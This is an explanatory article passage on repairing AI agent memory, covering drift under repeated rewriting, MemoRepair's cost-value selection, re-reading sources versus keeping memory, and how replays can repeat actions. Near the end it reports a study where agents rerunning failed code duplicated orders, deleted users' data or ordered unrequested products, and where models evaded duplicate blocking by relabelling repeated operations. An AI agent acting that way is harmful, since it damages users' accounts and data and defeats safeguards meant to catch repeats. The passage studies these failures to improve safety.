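Deleting entries helped, while editing them did the most harm. This suggests that it is better to delete a faulty record and write a new one from the original evidence than to ask a model to edit the old text. Every form of summarising also lost something, which is a reason to keep the original evidence.

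Zhang and colleagues explain the decline as drift. Each rewrite is new text based partly on the previous rewrite, so specific details gradually disappear. One entry about recolouring the largest object in a grid originally named the relevant measure, "max size". After 50 rounds it referred only to a "derived per-object numeric attribute", from which the model could no longer identify what to measure.

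Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all improved at first, then declined by 10 to 22 percentage points from their peaks. After 400 steps, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it. Using a smaller model for the rewriting to save money is also risky. When GPT-5-nano kept updating a memory that GPT-5.4 had built for household tasks, the memory became less useful to all three models that relied on it.

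These memories were lessons about puzzles and tasks, and short facts such as "refund window: 30 days" may survive rewriting better. A single broad replay also involves much less rewriting than hundreds of updates, so the risk is greater for an agent whose memory is repaired many times.

The repair benchmark would probably not detect this kind of damage. Broad replay scored 100% for preserving sound memories, but Wang and colleagues count a memory as preserved if it or its replacement is still active, without comparing their contents. A travel note that had lost the hotel's name would count as preserved, and the recurrence test would detect the loss only if the user's last question was about the hotel.

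### Choosing which memories to rebuild

MemoRepair, the method of Zhao and colleagues, withdraws every affected memory first, so its computation goes into restoring the useful ones. Restoring them still matters for recurrence, because missing facts count as failures in that measure.

MemoRepair chooses what to rebuild by maximising

total repair value − λ × total repair cost.

Rebuilding memory i contributes wᵢ − λcᵢ, where wᵢ is the memory's estimated value and cᵢ is the recomputation required. λ sets how much value each unit of recomputation must bring. The system attempts every repair it can when λ = 0 and rebuilds nothing when λ is very high.

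But some memories can't be rebuilt until others have been. Suppose the 45-day summary led to a case note, which the agent used to write a returns procedure and a saved reply. The values and costs below are invented, with λ = 0.3.

| Memory | Needs first | Value | Cost | Value − 0.3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case note | – | 1 | 10 | −2.0 |
| Returns procedure | Case note | 4 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Saved reply | Case note | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |

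The case note isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the system needs it to rebuild the procedure, the most valuable of the three. Together, the note and the procedure contribute +0.5, so the best choice is to rebuild both and leave the reply out of service. If λ rises to 0.4, the pair contributes −1, and the best choice is to rebuild nothing.

Every combination of three memories can be checked by hand, but 50 memories have about a quadrillion combinations. Zhao and colleagues convert the problem into a minimum cut, a standard problem of splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight. A computer can solve it exactly and quickly. The conversion works because λ gives each unit of recomputation a fixed weight. With a strict limit on total recomputation instead, the problem is much harder in general.

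At λ = 0.3, MemoRepair restored 91.1–94.3% as many memories as attempting every repair did, at 57–76% of the cost. The table shows the share of repairable descendants each approach restored and its cost, with the cost of attempting every repair set to 1.

| Benchmark and change | Every repair attempted | MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
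| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

The exact calculation accounts for part of the saving. A simpler rule that favoured memories with the most value per unit of recomputation restored fewer memories and required more recomputation in all six settings.

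The result depends on good estimates of value and required computation before the repair starts, which may be hard to get for a summary that the agent might need next month or never. The setting λ = 0.3 is also where returns on ToolBench begin to diminish sharply, so it may suit other agents less well.

### Reading the sources again

An agent could avoid repairing derived memories by not keeping any. It would read the current source documents whenever it needed an answer, and these would not include revoked documents. Chu used the hospital records and two 7-billion-parameter models to compare the computation required by this approach with that required to maintain memory.

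Local repair, which recomputes only what depended on the changed document, used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens after a revision than rebuilding the whole memory. But the revision was a small part of the total. These are the average tokens per patient for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, in the test where the hospital system revoked a misfiled record:

| Set-up | Building memory | Repair | Three answers | Total |
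|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the documents | 0 | 0 | 1,827 | 1,827 |
| Memory with local repair | 3,347 | 509 | 3,519 | 7,375 |
| Memory with full rebuilding | 3,351 | 2,856 | 3,511 | 9,717 |

Local repair accounts for only 7% of the total computation in its set-up. Even if repair had required no computation, keeping memory would have taken almost four times as much as re-reading. Across both models and all conditions in this test, the total with local repair was 3.5 to 4.3 times that of re-reading. The records were short, and the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the documents they came from, so the agent also read more text each time it answered.

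Memory uses fewer total tokens than re-reading the records only if it saves tokens on each later answer. If building and repairing the memory takes F extra tokens and each later answer saves s tokens, the agent breaks even after F/s answers. On short records, s was usually negative. After 20 further answers, memory with local repair had still used 1.8 to 2.9 times as many tokens in total as re-reading.

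Chu then lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding laboratory results, vital signs and nursing charts, which the medication task didn't use. At that length, memory began to save computation on average after 2 to 14 uses. With local repair, it took 7 uses for Qwen and 3 for Mistral. Part of the saving came from lost information. In the two longest sets of records, 225 of 520 attempts to extract facts from the added documents hit the output limit, so some of the documents' content never reached memory.

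Re-reading only the sources that the task allowed used the fewest tokens at every length. At a length of 10,000 tokens, it used about 5% as many tokens as reading everything. Memory restricted to the same sources used 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens per answer as re-reading them. Discounts for repeated input, which many model providers offer, also favour re-reading. For Qwen at the longest length, local repair was still cheaper than reading everything when repeated text cost half the normal price, but not when it cost a tenth.

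The evidence comes from one set of intensive-care records and two small models, with only six patients at the longest length. Source filtering was also easy because the researcher had specified which documents counted for each task. A support agent could likewise reread the shop's current refund policy each time. But a shopper's preference for black shoes may appear only in an old conversation, which the agent would first have to find among months of others.

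### Actions that a replay can repeat

Replaying a log can't undo what the agent has already done outside its own records, and may repeat it. Wang and colleagues therefore allow a tool that changes something to run again only if its effects can be reset or compensated for, or if it is idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. Their token counts don't include the harm from a repeated order or payment. Broad replay makes such harm more likely because it reruns every tool call, including those unrelated to the fault.

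Whether an action can be undone is separate from whether it is safe to repeat. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes compensatable actions, such as a mistaken notification that the agent can follow with a cancellation, from irreversible ones, such as a completed financial settlement. The benchmark *UndoBench* (2026) includes an urgent pager alert that is irreversible and has no protection against duplicates, so a replay could page someone twice. In another of its tasks, the notifications are also irreversible, but each carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request.

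Agents sometimes cause harm by repeating work. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied recorded runs on simulated apps where code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and ran it again. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent the full set of runs, the rate was 24.6%, with a 95% range of 15.6% to 34.4%. In two thirds of the harmful cases, the agent duplicated something, such as an order. In the rest, it deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for.

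None of these runs was a memory repair, and nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app. But replay has a similar weakness, since the model generates the new call and may word it differently from the old one. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had a model label its operations so that the software could block duplicates. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the repeated operation a new label.

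Comparing the contents of calls would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. It would also have flagged legitimate repeats in 30 cases, for example when an agent had emptied the cart after a rejected order and had to add the same product again.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends recording irreversible effects and reusing the recorded result during a replay. Suppose an agent pays a customer a refund based on another customer's record, and the customer who received it turns out to be entitled to one anyway. Rollback repair would invalidate the plan based on the wrong record, along with the payment and its confirmation. The new plan would again call for a refund, and without a safeguard the agent could pay twice. The repair therefore has to keep the fact that the payment was made while discarding the reasoning behind it.
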